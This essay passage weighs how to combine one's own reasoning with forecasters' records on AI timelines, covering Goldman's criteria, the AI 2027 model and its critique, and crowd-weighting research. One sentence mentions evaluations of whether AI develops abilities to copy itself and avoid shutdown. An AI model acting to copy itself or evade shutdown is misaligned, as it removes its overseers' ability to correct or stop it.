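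Ned Hall's *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004) makes much the same distinction, between experts who know more and experts who reason better. This distinction explains when screening off works. Once an expert who merely knows more has shared her information, the listener no longer needs her judgment, but the judgment of an expert who reasons better is still useful after she has shared everything she knows. Kokotajlo's record therefore still matters to someone who has read his arguments only if the 2021 essay came from better reasoning, and not just from an early interest in language models.

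How is an outsider supposed to tell which expert reasons better? Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who has to choose between two people who both claim expertise and who contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use:

- the arguments that the two present for their own views and against each other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including through degrees and other credentials
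- their interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman doubts that arguments can help a novice much directly, since only an expert can assess many of their premises, but they may help indirectly. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the novice can infer that the first probably knows more, even if they can't judge any single answer. Goldman calls this a delicate matter, because a quick and polished reply may only mean that the speaker has practiced debating.

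Counting supporters is also risky. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show that a guru's followers can add no evidence to the guru's own opinion. If a second person is just as likely to agree with the first when the claim is false as when it is true, the second opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1, even if the second person doesn't always agree. A dozen AI forecasters who all moved their dates after reading one METR report may provide little more evidence than the report does, unless some of them would have noticed if it was wrong.

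An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out. Goldman cites a comparison of published cancer drug studies in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies paid for. But both sides of a dispute often have something to gain, and a whole field can share a bias. People who work on AI, or on its dangers, may all have some interest in AI being important.

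Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice who can't answer a field's questions can still check some of the answers later, because a question can be hard at one time and easy at another. In the year 2000 only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anybody there will be able to check by looking up. Someone who repeatedly gets such questions right, especially where there were countless possible answers, must have some special knowledge or method, and the novice can conclude this without understanding the method. Proven experts can then vouch for people who have no record of their own.

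Goldman's solution of checking experts' track records works less well for AGI dates. An astronomer's eclipse forecast is trustworthy because astronomers have correctly predicted hundreds of eclipses with the same method, but there are no past arrivals of AGI on which to test a forecasting method. Goldman himself cautions that novices will only occasionally be able to find out experts' records.

### The model behind *AI 2027*

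*AI 2027* came with a published timeline model and its code, which gave readers an unusually good chance to judge the argument for themselves. Lifland and a colleague used the model to estimate when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's programming work far faster and more cheaply than a person. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long criticism of the model.

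The simpler of the model's two methods starts from METR's measurements of time horizons. It sets the 80%-success horizon at 15 minutes in early 2025 and calculates when the horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder. The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to a curve in which the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, and roughly 40% to one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Titotal mainly objected to the accelerating curve.

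Suppose the first doubling takes 5 months. The second takes 4.5 months, the third 4.05, and so on. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

so the curve reaches infinity after 50 months. Most of the growth comes right at the end:

| Doublings completed | Months elapsed | Time horizon, starting from 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32.6 | 256 hours |
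| 20 | 43.9 | About 130 years of full-time work |
| 30 | 47.9 | About 134,000 years of full-time work |
| Infinitely many | 50 | Infinite |

With steady five-month doublings, the horizon after 50 months would be only 256 hours. (The model's own central estimate for the first doubling was 4.5 months, which puts infinity at 45 months.)

The 50 months don't depend on how capable AI is at the start. An AI limited to 15-nanosecond tasks would need about 36 more doublings to catch up, but its task length would still reach infinity on the same day. When a Reddit user ran the published code with this starting value, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in mid-2026, though the median moved out to 2035. A forecast that barely changes with such a different starting value depends much more on the assumed shape of the curve than on what AI can do now.

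The date is also very sensitive to the 10% figure, which the original model treated as certain. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the projection would reach infinity after 100 months, and at 15% it would do so after 33. The group gave the figure as 15% in the caption of a graph it published to illustrate its forecast.

Titotal accepted that a curve reaching infinity can be a fair approximation for a few years, even if it becomes absurd later. But titotal thought such an unusual curve needs good reasons, and found the ones offered weak. One was that METR's recent data showed a doubling time of about 3.5 months, compared with 7 months over the whole period since 2019. That supports faster growth, but not this curve in particular, since many other curves also grow faster. Titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's eleven data points about equally well. By 2030, one reached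 an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

The model's other method had a similar problem. Its description included a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research. The curve predicted when AI would match the best humans on the test, but the simulation never used it. Instead, the simulation used the forecasters' own estimates of the date, which differed considerably from the curve's prediction.

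### What Lifland conceded and what he defended

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 reward for finding mistakes. They agreed that the graph they had shared didn't represent a typical run of the model. They also withdrew one argument for acceleration, that companies now release models sooner after training them. Titotal had pointed out that these shorter delays would make progress look faster than it was.

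They disagreed on the main points. Lifland expected acceleration because he thought longer tasks don't keep requiring new skills at the same rate. In his view, going from tasks of 100 years to tasks of 1,000 years is probably much easier than going from one day to ten. Titotal thought this was particularly doubtful for AI, which learns from examples, because there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. Neither had data on this. Lifland also said that without any built-in acceleration, a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be significantly less likely, but the chance would still be above 10% if the model's other assumptions held.

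Lifland was clearly right about one detail, where outside judgment improved on a fitted curve. Titotal had shown that a curve fitted freely to the RE-Bench scores would level off at about 0.5, meaning that AI had almost stopped improving. Lifland replied that the test's own reference solutions score 1.0, so a ceiling of 0.5 makes no sense and any sensible forecaster would set a higher one by hand.

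More broadly, Lifland argued that a model has to include everything important, even where there are no data. Leaving out the effect of AI on AI research, for example, amounts to assuming that the effect is zero. He called the model the "least bad" one available. By then he had already posted an updated version that treated the 10% figure as uncertain. It gave medians of 2029 and 2030, with a chance of roughly 25–40% by the end of 2027.

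A commenter on this exchange objected that if the forecasters chose the type of curve and then the settings that felt right, they might as well have drawn the graph by hand. In the commenter's view, the forecast then amounted to a feeling about when AI would arrive, held by smart people with a good record of predicting AI. The commenter gave that feeling real weight, but considered it a completely different kind of evidence from the extension of an established trend. Lifland accepted that the number of free settings was a reason to distrust the forecast, but denied that the model merely repeated what its authors already thought, because it had changed their minds. Kokotajlo had moved his median later, to 2028, largely because of it.

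I think the commenter is mostly right, and the point reverses Yudkowsky's equation. *AI 2027* published its reasoning in much more detail than most forecasts, but the inputs that matter most came from its authors' judgment, so a reader who has studied the whole model still needs to know how good that judgment is. Publishing the model was still worthwhile, because it let people test the forecast with a starting value of 15 nanoseconds, which they couldn't have done with an unexplained hunch. Readers who couldn't follow the mathematics could also learn from the exchange indirectly, as Goldman describes, by seeing which criticisms the authors accepted. Those concessions are good evidence that titotal understood the model, but not that AI will arrive late, and titotal declined to offer an alternative date.

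### What later progress says about the model

By early May 2026, AI had reached a time horizon of about 3.1 hours at 80% success, roughly fourteen months after the release of the model that had scored 15 minutes. That increase is about 3.6 doublings. It would take 14.3 months on the accelerating curve, which starts with a 4.5-month doubling, and 16.3 months if every doubling took 4.5 months. The accelerating curve is closer to the actual time, but so is a steady doubling time of four months, which gives 14.5 months. Progress was faster than METR's long-run trend, but we can't tell from these numbers whether it was also accelerating as that curve assumes.

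The curves will separate later. In August 2027, thirty months after the start, the accelerating curve gives a horizon of about 345 hours and the steady four-month doubling gives about 45 hours. By then it may be hard to find enough tasks that long to measure either.

These calculations leave out another part of the model, in which AI speeds up AI research. Titotal reconstructed a full version using one forecaster's central settings, and it predicted a superhuman coder in mid-2026, but none arrived. When the forecasters graded themselves, however, time horizons were growing at 104% of the pace their model implied. Both results can be correct because the model is many simulated runs with different settings rather than one curve. That flexibility makes the model hard to refute, so its successes are also weaker evidence for it.

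Even a superhuman coder in 2027 wouldn't show that the 10% rule was right. AI might reach that level because it sped up research, as METR reported in November 2026, whereas the model assumed its built-in acceleration would happen regardless of that speedup. Several of titotal's alternative curves also reach the threshold for a superhuman coder by 2027 if it is set low enough. The forecasters disagreed about that threshold. Lifland's central estimate was tasks that take ten years, while his colleague's was tasks that take six weeks.

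### Larsen's case against deferring to superforecasters

Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argues that the opinions of superforecasters should make almost no difference to what anyone believes about AI. He gives four good reasons for deferring to a person, and finds that superforecasters don't qualify under any of them:

| Reason to defer | Larsen's view of superforecasters on AI |
|---|---|
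| A visibly good record on that exact subject | Their record on AI is bad, because they keep underestimating benchmark scores |
| Membership of a field that strictly selects people for being right, as mathematics does | Their selection is nowhere near as strict |
| Clear, correct arguments that regularly change the listener's mind | They are reasonable people who don't know much about AI |
| Much greater intelligence than the listener's, together with honesty | Their selection for intelligence is no better a reason than a perfect score on a college entrance exam |

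The reason based on superforecasters' record has the most evidence behind it. In the 2022 tournament, they gave much lower probabilities than domain experts did to the AI results that actually occurred. Larsen anticipated the objection that benchmarks don't measure AI's effect on the real world, and he doubted that superforecasters would have predicted company revenue any better. Their forecasts of revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic, at least, were also too low.

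His verdict on their arguments rests on much less evidence. He had talked to only a few superforecasters about AI, and they mostly told him that new technologies have rarely threatened human survival. A former Metaculus employee who asked professional forecasters about their timelines similarly reported that they often neither knew the main arguments nor wanted to discuss them. These are impressions from private conversations, and people who find superforecasters' conclusions strange may be quick to decide that the superforecasters haven't understood the arguments.

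A critic in the same discussion called this partly circular, saying that Larsen uses superforecasters' disagreement with his views on good reasoning about AI as a reason to discount them. Larsen agreed that he was using his own views to dismiss theirs, but denied that this was circular. He said one proper reason to defer to people is that they make arguments the listener judges to be correct, and he had claimed only that superforecasters don't meet that test. He said the real disagreement is about which past cases AI resembles. He thinks AI is more like the arrival of a more intelligent species than like an ordinary new technology.

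Some of what the critic objected to is unavoidable. Suppose good forecasters are right about timelines 80% of the time and poor ones 50%, and two readers start with even odds that a forecaster is good. The forecaster then predicts a long timeline. A reader who was already 90% sure of a short timeline should now think the forecaster is only 34% likely to be good. A reader who was 90% sure of a long one should put it at 60%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, and they now disagree about the forecaster as well as about AI. Elga similarly says he would follow his weather forecaster on snow, but not if she predicted a rain of eggplants.

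But a reader can't become more confident in their own judgment this way. Elga calls it absurd to think you could learn that you are better than an equally qualified friend simply by listing your disagreements and assuming that the friend made most of the mistakes. Something outside the dispute has to show who was mistaken. Benchmark results do this, because superforecasters and AI researchers agree on what the scores were. Larsen's argument from their record therefore isn't circular, but his argument from the quality of their reasoning is, at least for anyone who doesn't already share his view of AI.

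The critic also asked how far a few benchmark errors should lower trust in superforecasters on a much broader question. Timelines and their consequences depend on what AI can do, how it is regulated and how quickly businesses adopt it, and nobody has a proven record on all three. Another participant placed forecasting questions on a scale from geopolitics, where superforecasters do well, to choosing the best chess move, where they would lose to chess players. It is unclear where long-range AI forecasts belong on that scale. Larsen's evidence is a good enough reason to stop treating superforecasters as the default authority on AI progress, but it doesn't support the claim of "almost no difference".

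Larsen has a separate reason for wanting less deference, which would apply even to excellent forecasters. If everyone adjusts to everyone else, fewer people think of anything new, and errors spread through the whole group. He would rather people state the views they reached themselves, even if that makes each statement less accurate on average. That is a good policy for a discussion, but someone deciding whether to change careers needs the most accurate probability available.

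### Can anyone grade the reasoning itself?

People would need track records less if they could reliably score an argument before its conclusion could be tested. Karvetski and colleagues (2022), in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, used text-analysis software to compare written explanations from forecasters of very different ability. The best forecasters more often compared an event with a class of similar events, wrote more about the past, and did more to weigh conflicting considerations.

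These habits help identify a good forecaster when there is no record to look at, but they don't show that a particular argument is sound. They would not help much with Larsen's dispute, because he and the superforecasters both use a comparison class and disagree about whether the right one is new technologies or new species. Writers who know what a grader is looking for can also add a comparison class to any conclusion.

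People might instead find the better argument by debating thoroughly. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 and published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They brought together 11 people who were skeptical that AI threatens humanity and 11 who were concerned. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, found through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for the questions their disagreement depended on. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

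They were forecasting the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovers:

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's probability was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

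Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by then. They differed far more about what would follow. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

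Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this to differences in general outlook. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants trusted such arguments more, and started from the fact that the arrival of humans had wiped out many less intelligent species. These are judgments about how much weight to give a certain kind of argument, and a written argument can't establish how much weight its own kind deserves.

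The experiment was small, and its participants were chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how often debate works in general. But it still raises a serious problem with the advice to ignore forecasters' records and judge their arguments. Two groups of capable people studied the same arguments for weeks and ended up with estimates of 0.12% and 20%, so at least one group must have judged the arguments very badly without being able to tell.

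The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Even after many hours spent on the arguments, both groups also expected to learn a good deal from whether trusted peers in their own group changed their minds.

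## How should a record and an argument be combined?

A reader who has studied the arguments about AI timelines, and who also respects a forecaster's record, can average their own forecast with the forecaster's. The calculation is easy, but choosing how much weight to give the forecaster is harder. One way to do it takes four steps:

1. Form a view from the arguments and write down a probability, if possible before seeing the forecaster's number.
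2. Examine the record. How many resolved questions does it contain, and how independent were they? Does it include the misses? How close were the questions to this one?
3. Choose a weight for the forecaster between 0% and 100%. The reader's own view gets the rest.
4. Convert both probabilities to log-odds, take the weighted average, and convert the result back.

The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Suppose the reader gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and the forecaster gives it 60%. The corresponding log-odds are −1.39 and 0.41. With a weight of 25% on the forecaster, the average is 0.75 × (−1.39) + 0.25 × 0.41 = −0.94, which converts to a probability of 28%.

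The forecaster's odds (3 to 2) are six times the reader's (1 to 4), so a weight of *w* multiplies the reader's odds by 6 to the power *w*. Each weight therefore treats the forecaster's opinion as evidence with a certain likelihood ratio:

| Weight on the forecaster | Combined probability | Equivalent likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 1 |
| 25% | 28% | 1.6 |
| 35% | 32% | 1.9 |
| 50% | 38% | 2.4 |
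| 75% | 49% | 3.8 |
| 100% | 60% | 6 |

If a good record leads the reader to raise the forecaster's weight from 25% to 35%, the answer rises by only four points. One famous hit may raise it even less. Suppose the reader would give a skilled forecaster a weight of 60% and anyone else 20%. If a bold call raises the chance that the forecaster is skilled from 5% to 24%, as in the earlier example, the average weight rises from 22% to about 30%, and the answer rises from 27% to 30%.

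A few percentage points of probability can still move a median date by years. Suppose the same reader gives the milestone a 35% chance by 2035 and 50% by 2040, while the forecaster gives 75% and 80%. If the reader averages the two forecasts at each date and gives the forecaster's a weight of 25%, the reader's median moves from 2040 to about 2037. With a weight of 35%, it moves to about 2035. The median moves this far because the reader's probabilities rise slowly from year to year.

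An ordinary average of the probabilities would give similar answers here (30% instead of 28%, for example), but the methods differ greatly when one side is very confident. In the 2023 debate on AI risk, the skeptics ended at 0.12% and the concerned group at 20%. The ordinary average of those figures is 10%, while the log-odds average is 1.7%. Averaging log-odds matches the way independent evidence adds up, but it gives extreme views great influence, and a single forecast of 0% makes the result zero however little weight it gets. When two estimates are this far apart, it is better to report both than to rely on either average.

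### Choosing the weight

How much weight to give a forecaster's view depends on the reader's skill as well as the forecaster's. Most readers have no scored forecasts of their own, so they have no track record to set against the forecaster's. A weight of 25% may suit a reader whose own estimate of 20% already draws on several other forecasters, but a newcomer who arrived at 20% in an afternoon has little reason to give their own estimate the other 75%.

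People tend to trust their own judgment too much. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) reviews experiments in which people make an estimate, hear someone else's, and may then revise their own. They typically move about 30% of the way towards the advice, while averaging the two estimates would mean moving 50%. In one experiment, people kept their own answer 36% of the time and adopted the adviser's only 10% of the time.

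In principle, a reader could calculate the weight. Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, give the formula for two forecasters who don't lean consistently too high or too low. If *r* is the size of the forecaster's typical error divided by the reader's, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the best weight on the forecaster is:

(1 − *ρr*) / (1 + *r*² − 2*ρr*)

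If the forecaster and the reader are equally accurate, the formula gives the forecaster a weight of 50%. But when their errors are highly correlated, small differences in accuracy change the weight drastically. With a correlation of 0.9, a forecaster whose errors are 10% smaller than the reader's should get a weight of 100%, while one whose errors are 10% larger should get about 4%. Nobody can measure AI forecasters' errors nearly that precisely, so the weight has to be a judgment.

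Using the wrong weight often adds little error. When the forecaster's errors are 10% smaller than the reader's, a reader who gives the forecaster 50% weight instead of the ideal 100% makes errors only about 3% larger than necessary. A weight near 50% is therefore a reasonable starting point when two people seem about equally well informed, and a record should shift that weight only to the extent that the record passes the tests in the second step.

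### What happens when researchers weight people by their records

Averaging several people with good records usually works better than following the one with the best record. Mannes, Soll and Larrick tested this on about 31,700 estimates that people made in laboratory studies, and on about 28,000 forecasts of the American economy by professional economists. (Their manuscript is an early version of a paper they published in 2014 as *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*.) The table shows how much smaller the errors were than those of the average person in the group, when the researchers ranked people on their whole record so far:

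| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economists' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the person with the best record | 25% smaller | 10% smaller |
| Average everyone | 37% smaller | 21% smaller |
| Average a few people with the best records (2 to 10) | 42% smaller | 24% smaller |

The small groups clearly beat the single best person. Their lead over the average of everyone was too small to be certain, although groups of some sizes did beat it. For the economists, six people were enough when the researchers used whole records, and three when they used only the latest round. Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* describes a later analysis of the same survey, in which the top ten economists, ranked on the previous five quarters, beat the whole panel.

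Picking a single forecaster is risky. Sung Won Sohn, the economist who came first after visiting a clothing company, ranked 34th for growth and 32nd for inflation in the next half-year. Still, when Mannes and colleagues offered students a bonus for accuracy and a choice between one economist's forecast and the average of all eleven, the students chose a single economist 80% of the time. Other students could pick any number of economists. Of the 80 students in the two groups, only 16 did better than they would have by averaging all the economists in every round.

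Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, found a better way to use records than ranking people by their scores. They measured each person's contribution, which is how much the crowd's average forecast improves when that person is included. Their method drops everyone who makes the crowd worse and weights the rest by how much they help. They tried it on 104 questions from a public forecasting website, using the 420 people who had answered at least ten. The results were:

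| Way of combining forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Weights based on contribution | 0.117 |
| Simple average | 0.163 |
| Always saying 50% | 0.250 |
| Weights based on each person's own past scores | 0.227 |

Weighting forecasters by their own scores produced worse results than weighting them equally. Budescu and Chen explain that forecasters tend to be right and wrong together, so raw scores don't distinguish them well. A contribution score is higher for people who are right when the crowd is wrong. People on the site also chose which questions to answer, as people who forecast AI do, so some may have earned good scores by choosing easy ones. Checking whether a person's forecasts would have improved the consensus of the time is therefore more informative than counting their correct predictions.

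The method also worked on 90 new questions, where it beat the simple average 71 times. About 60% of the original gain came from choosing whom to include, and the rest from giving the better forecasters more weight. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied it to a geopolitical tournament that ran for several years. *Crowd Prediction Systems*, a 2016 comparison, supports the same general approach. It found that small elite crowds beat larger, less select ones whether people traded on a market or entered probabilities.

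Weighting fails when nobody in the group can forecast the subject. In the European Central Bank's survey, economists' forecasts of growth were worse than giving every range of outcomes the same probability, and weighting them by contribution didn't fix this. Weighting did help with inflation, where the best result came from a simple average of the top six contributors. But 41% of the economists improved the crowd's forecasts of one subject and not the other, so a record on AI benchmarks may likewise be a poor guide to who can forecast AGI.

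These methods also need more data than most AI forecasters can supply. Huang and colleagues tested how many past forecasts each economist in the European survey needed before weighting reliably beat a simple average. For inflation, 32 were enough to estimate the best possible weights, and contribution weights needed fewer. For unemployment, the best possible weights needed about 48 and contribution weights about 40. Slides from the Good Judgment Project's *Contribution weighted model* recommend 40 practice questions and 15 contributors. Someone comparing five AI forecasters who each have a handful of scored predictions should weight them equally, unless there is another strong reason to prefer one.

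### Counting the same evidence twice

Agreement among AI forecasters is weaker evidence than it looks, because they read one another's work and use the same data. Suppose five of them each give the milestone a 60% chance, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8 (an assumed figure). The formula used earlier for linked predictions makes them equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent forecasters. Averaging their predictions reduces the typical error by only about 8% compared with one forecaster's, whereas the reduction would be 55% if the five were independent.

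A reader who treats forecasters with shared evidence as independent can end up more confident than any of them. Giving one forecaster a weight of 25% multiplies the reader's odds by 1.57. If the reader starts at 20% and applies that factor for each of five forecasters, their probability rises to 70%, even though none of the forecasters is above 60%. That would be justified only if each forecaster had separate evidence. Counting the five as 1.2 independent forecasters gives 30%.

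To avoid double counting, a reader can group forecasters by the evidence they rely on and give each group one weight. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead work on the same models and changed their forecasts after the same METR report, so they belong mostly in one group. Adding a fourth person from their circle would help less than adding an economist who starts from how quickly businesses adopt new technology, even if the economist's record is slightly worse.

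The reader's own estimate can also draw on the forecaster's work. If someone arrived at 20% by reading *AI 2027*, their estimate already partly reflects Kokotajlo's views, and giving his forecast a weight of 35% would then give him more influence than they intended. The reader can correct for this by asking what their estimate would have been without his work.

People can agree with this advice and still find it hard to follow. The Fuqua School of Business describes research by Jack Soll and colleagues in which people who saw only advisers' areas of expertise preferred a varied group, while people who saw only the advisers' predictions preferred a group that agreed, even though varied groups naturally disagree more. Someone reading AI forecasts may likewise feel reassured by five matching dates, although they would learn more from two forecasters who use different methods and give dates ten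 years apart.

Forecasters can also change their predictions in the same direction because the evidence has changed. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that, before ChatGPT, a "short" timeline could mean ten to twenty years. Forecasters with very different views have since moved to earlier dates. Some may have been imitating others, but they all saw the same new models, so it would be surprising if only one side had changed its predictions.

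### Does deference make groups worse?

Deferring to the best forecaster can make individuals more accurate but the group's majority view less accurate. Suppose eleven people judge whether AGI will arrive by 2035. On questions like this, one of them is right 70% of the time and the other ten are right 60% of the time, with independent errors. If they all judge for themselves, the majority is right 77% of the time. If the ten copy the best judge, each of them improves from 60% to 70%, but the majority's accuracy falls to 70%. Outsiders who see all eleven agree also can't tell that ten of them copied the other one.

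*The problem of graceful deference*, a November 2025 post, gives a real example. Its author worked on decision theory in 2016 mainly because Yudkowsky did, but when asked why, used to give a technical justification. The author believes that many others deferred in the same way, and that the field therefore put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build AGI. The author also considers the current consensus that AGI will arrive within a decade somewhat overconfident and partly unreal, because many who repeat it have no reasons of their own.

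Wei Dai, another longtime writer on AI risk, replied that people planning to spend their careers on the subject could have become experts first, and that some of Yudkowsky's mistakes were visible at the time. The author agreed that people should defer less, but said that mastering even one of the relevant questions could take a career. Both points can be right, because someone who works on AI full time has much less excuse for copying someone else's timeline than someone who needs one only to choose a degree.

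*Why should I have opinions about AI timelines*, from March 2026, is a first-hand account of the temptation to defer to forecasters. Its author reasoned that Kokotajlo and Cotra were smarter and better informed, and half-jokingly considered rolling a die to choose whose timeline to adopt. The author decided against this partly because blind deference leads to groupthink, and because the quality of surveys and prediction markets depends on participants thinking independently. Someone who copies a date also doesn't know how to update it when new evidence arrives.

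But the post doesn't recommend private judgment as a safe alternative. Nobody works out an AI timeline entirely alone, and its author thinks that people who reason from first principles about complicated subjects often do worse than those who defer. Even choosing an authority takes judgment, since following Metaculus, Yudkowsky or a typical machine learning professor would lead to very different dates. Private judgment doesn't guarantee independence either. The 77% in the example depends on people making independent mistakes, and people who read the same blogs and talk to the same friends can all make the same mistake without deferring to anyone.

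A crowd can stay accurate when its members discuss a question. Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* describes research in which small groups debated a question and agreed on an answer. The average of four groups' answers in a laboratory was more accurate than the average answer of 5,180 people at a live event. The groups debated separately, so one group's mistake couldn't spread to the others. AI forecasting is closer to a single long conversation, in which a persuasive mistake can reach almost everyone.

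### What to say and what to act on

Much of this conflict disappears if people state one number in debate and act on another. In the example, each of the eleven people should state their own judgment, even though ten of them know that someone else is more reliable. They can then all act on the majority's answer, which is right 77% of the time. This is better for each of them than copying the best judge, but it works only if they give their honest views first.

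The reader in the first example could therefore say, "The arguments alone get me to 20%, but I'm planning around 32% because I give this forecaster some weight." If the reader says only "32%", a friend may average that with the forecaster's 60% and get 46%, unknowingly counting the forecaster twice. Averaging the reader's own 20% with the forecaster's 60% would have given 38%. *Tools for deferring gracefully*, a companion to the November 2025 post, advises people to notice when they might be deferring and say so. Critics can then look for flaws in the original forecaster's argument instead of arguing with dozens of people who repeat it.

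A reader making a decision should use the combined number, but it often doesn't need to be exact. Suppose the reader would change careers if the chance of the milestone by 2030 were above 25%. Any weight on the forecaster above about 16% leads to the same decision, so the reader doesn't need to settle whether the record deserves a weight of 25% or 35%. If the threshold were 35%, the forecaster would need a weight of at least 43%. The reader would then only have to decide whether the forecaster deserves nearly as much trust as they give themselves, which is easier than choosing an exact weight.
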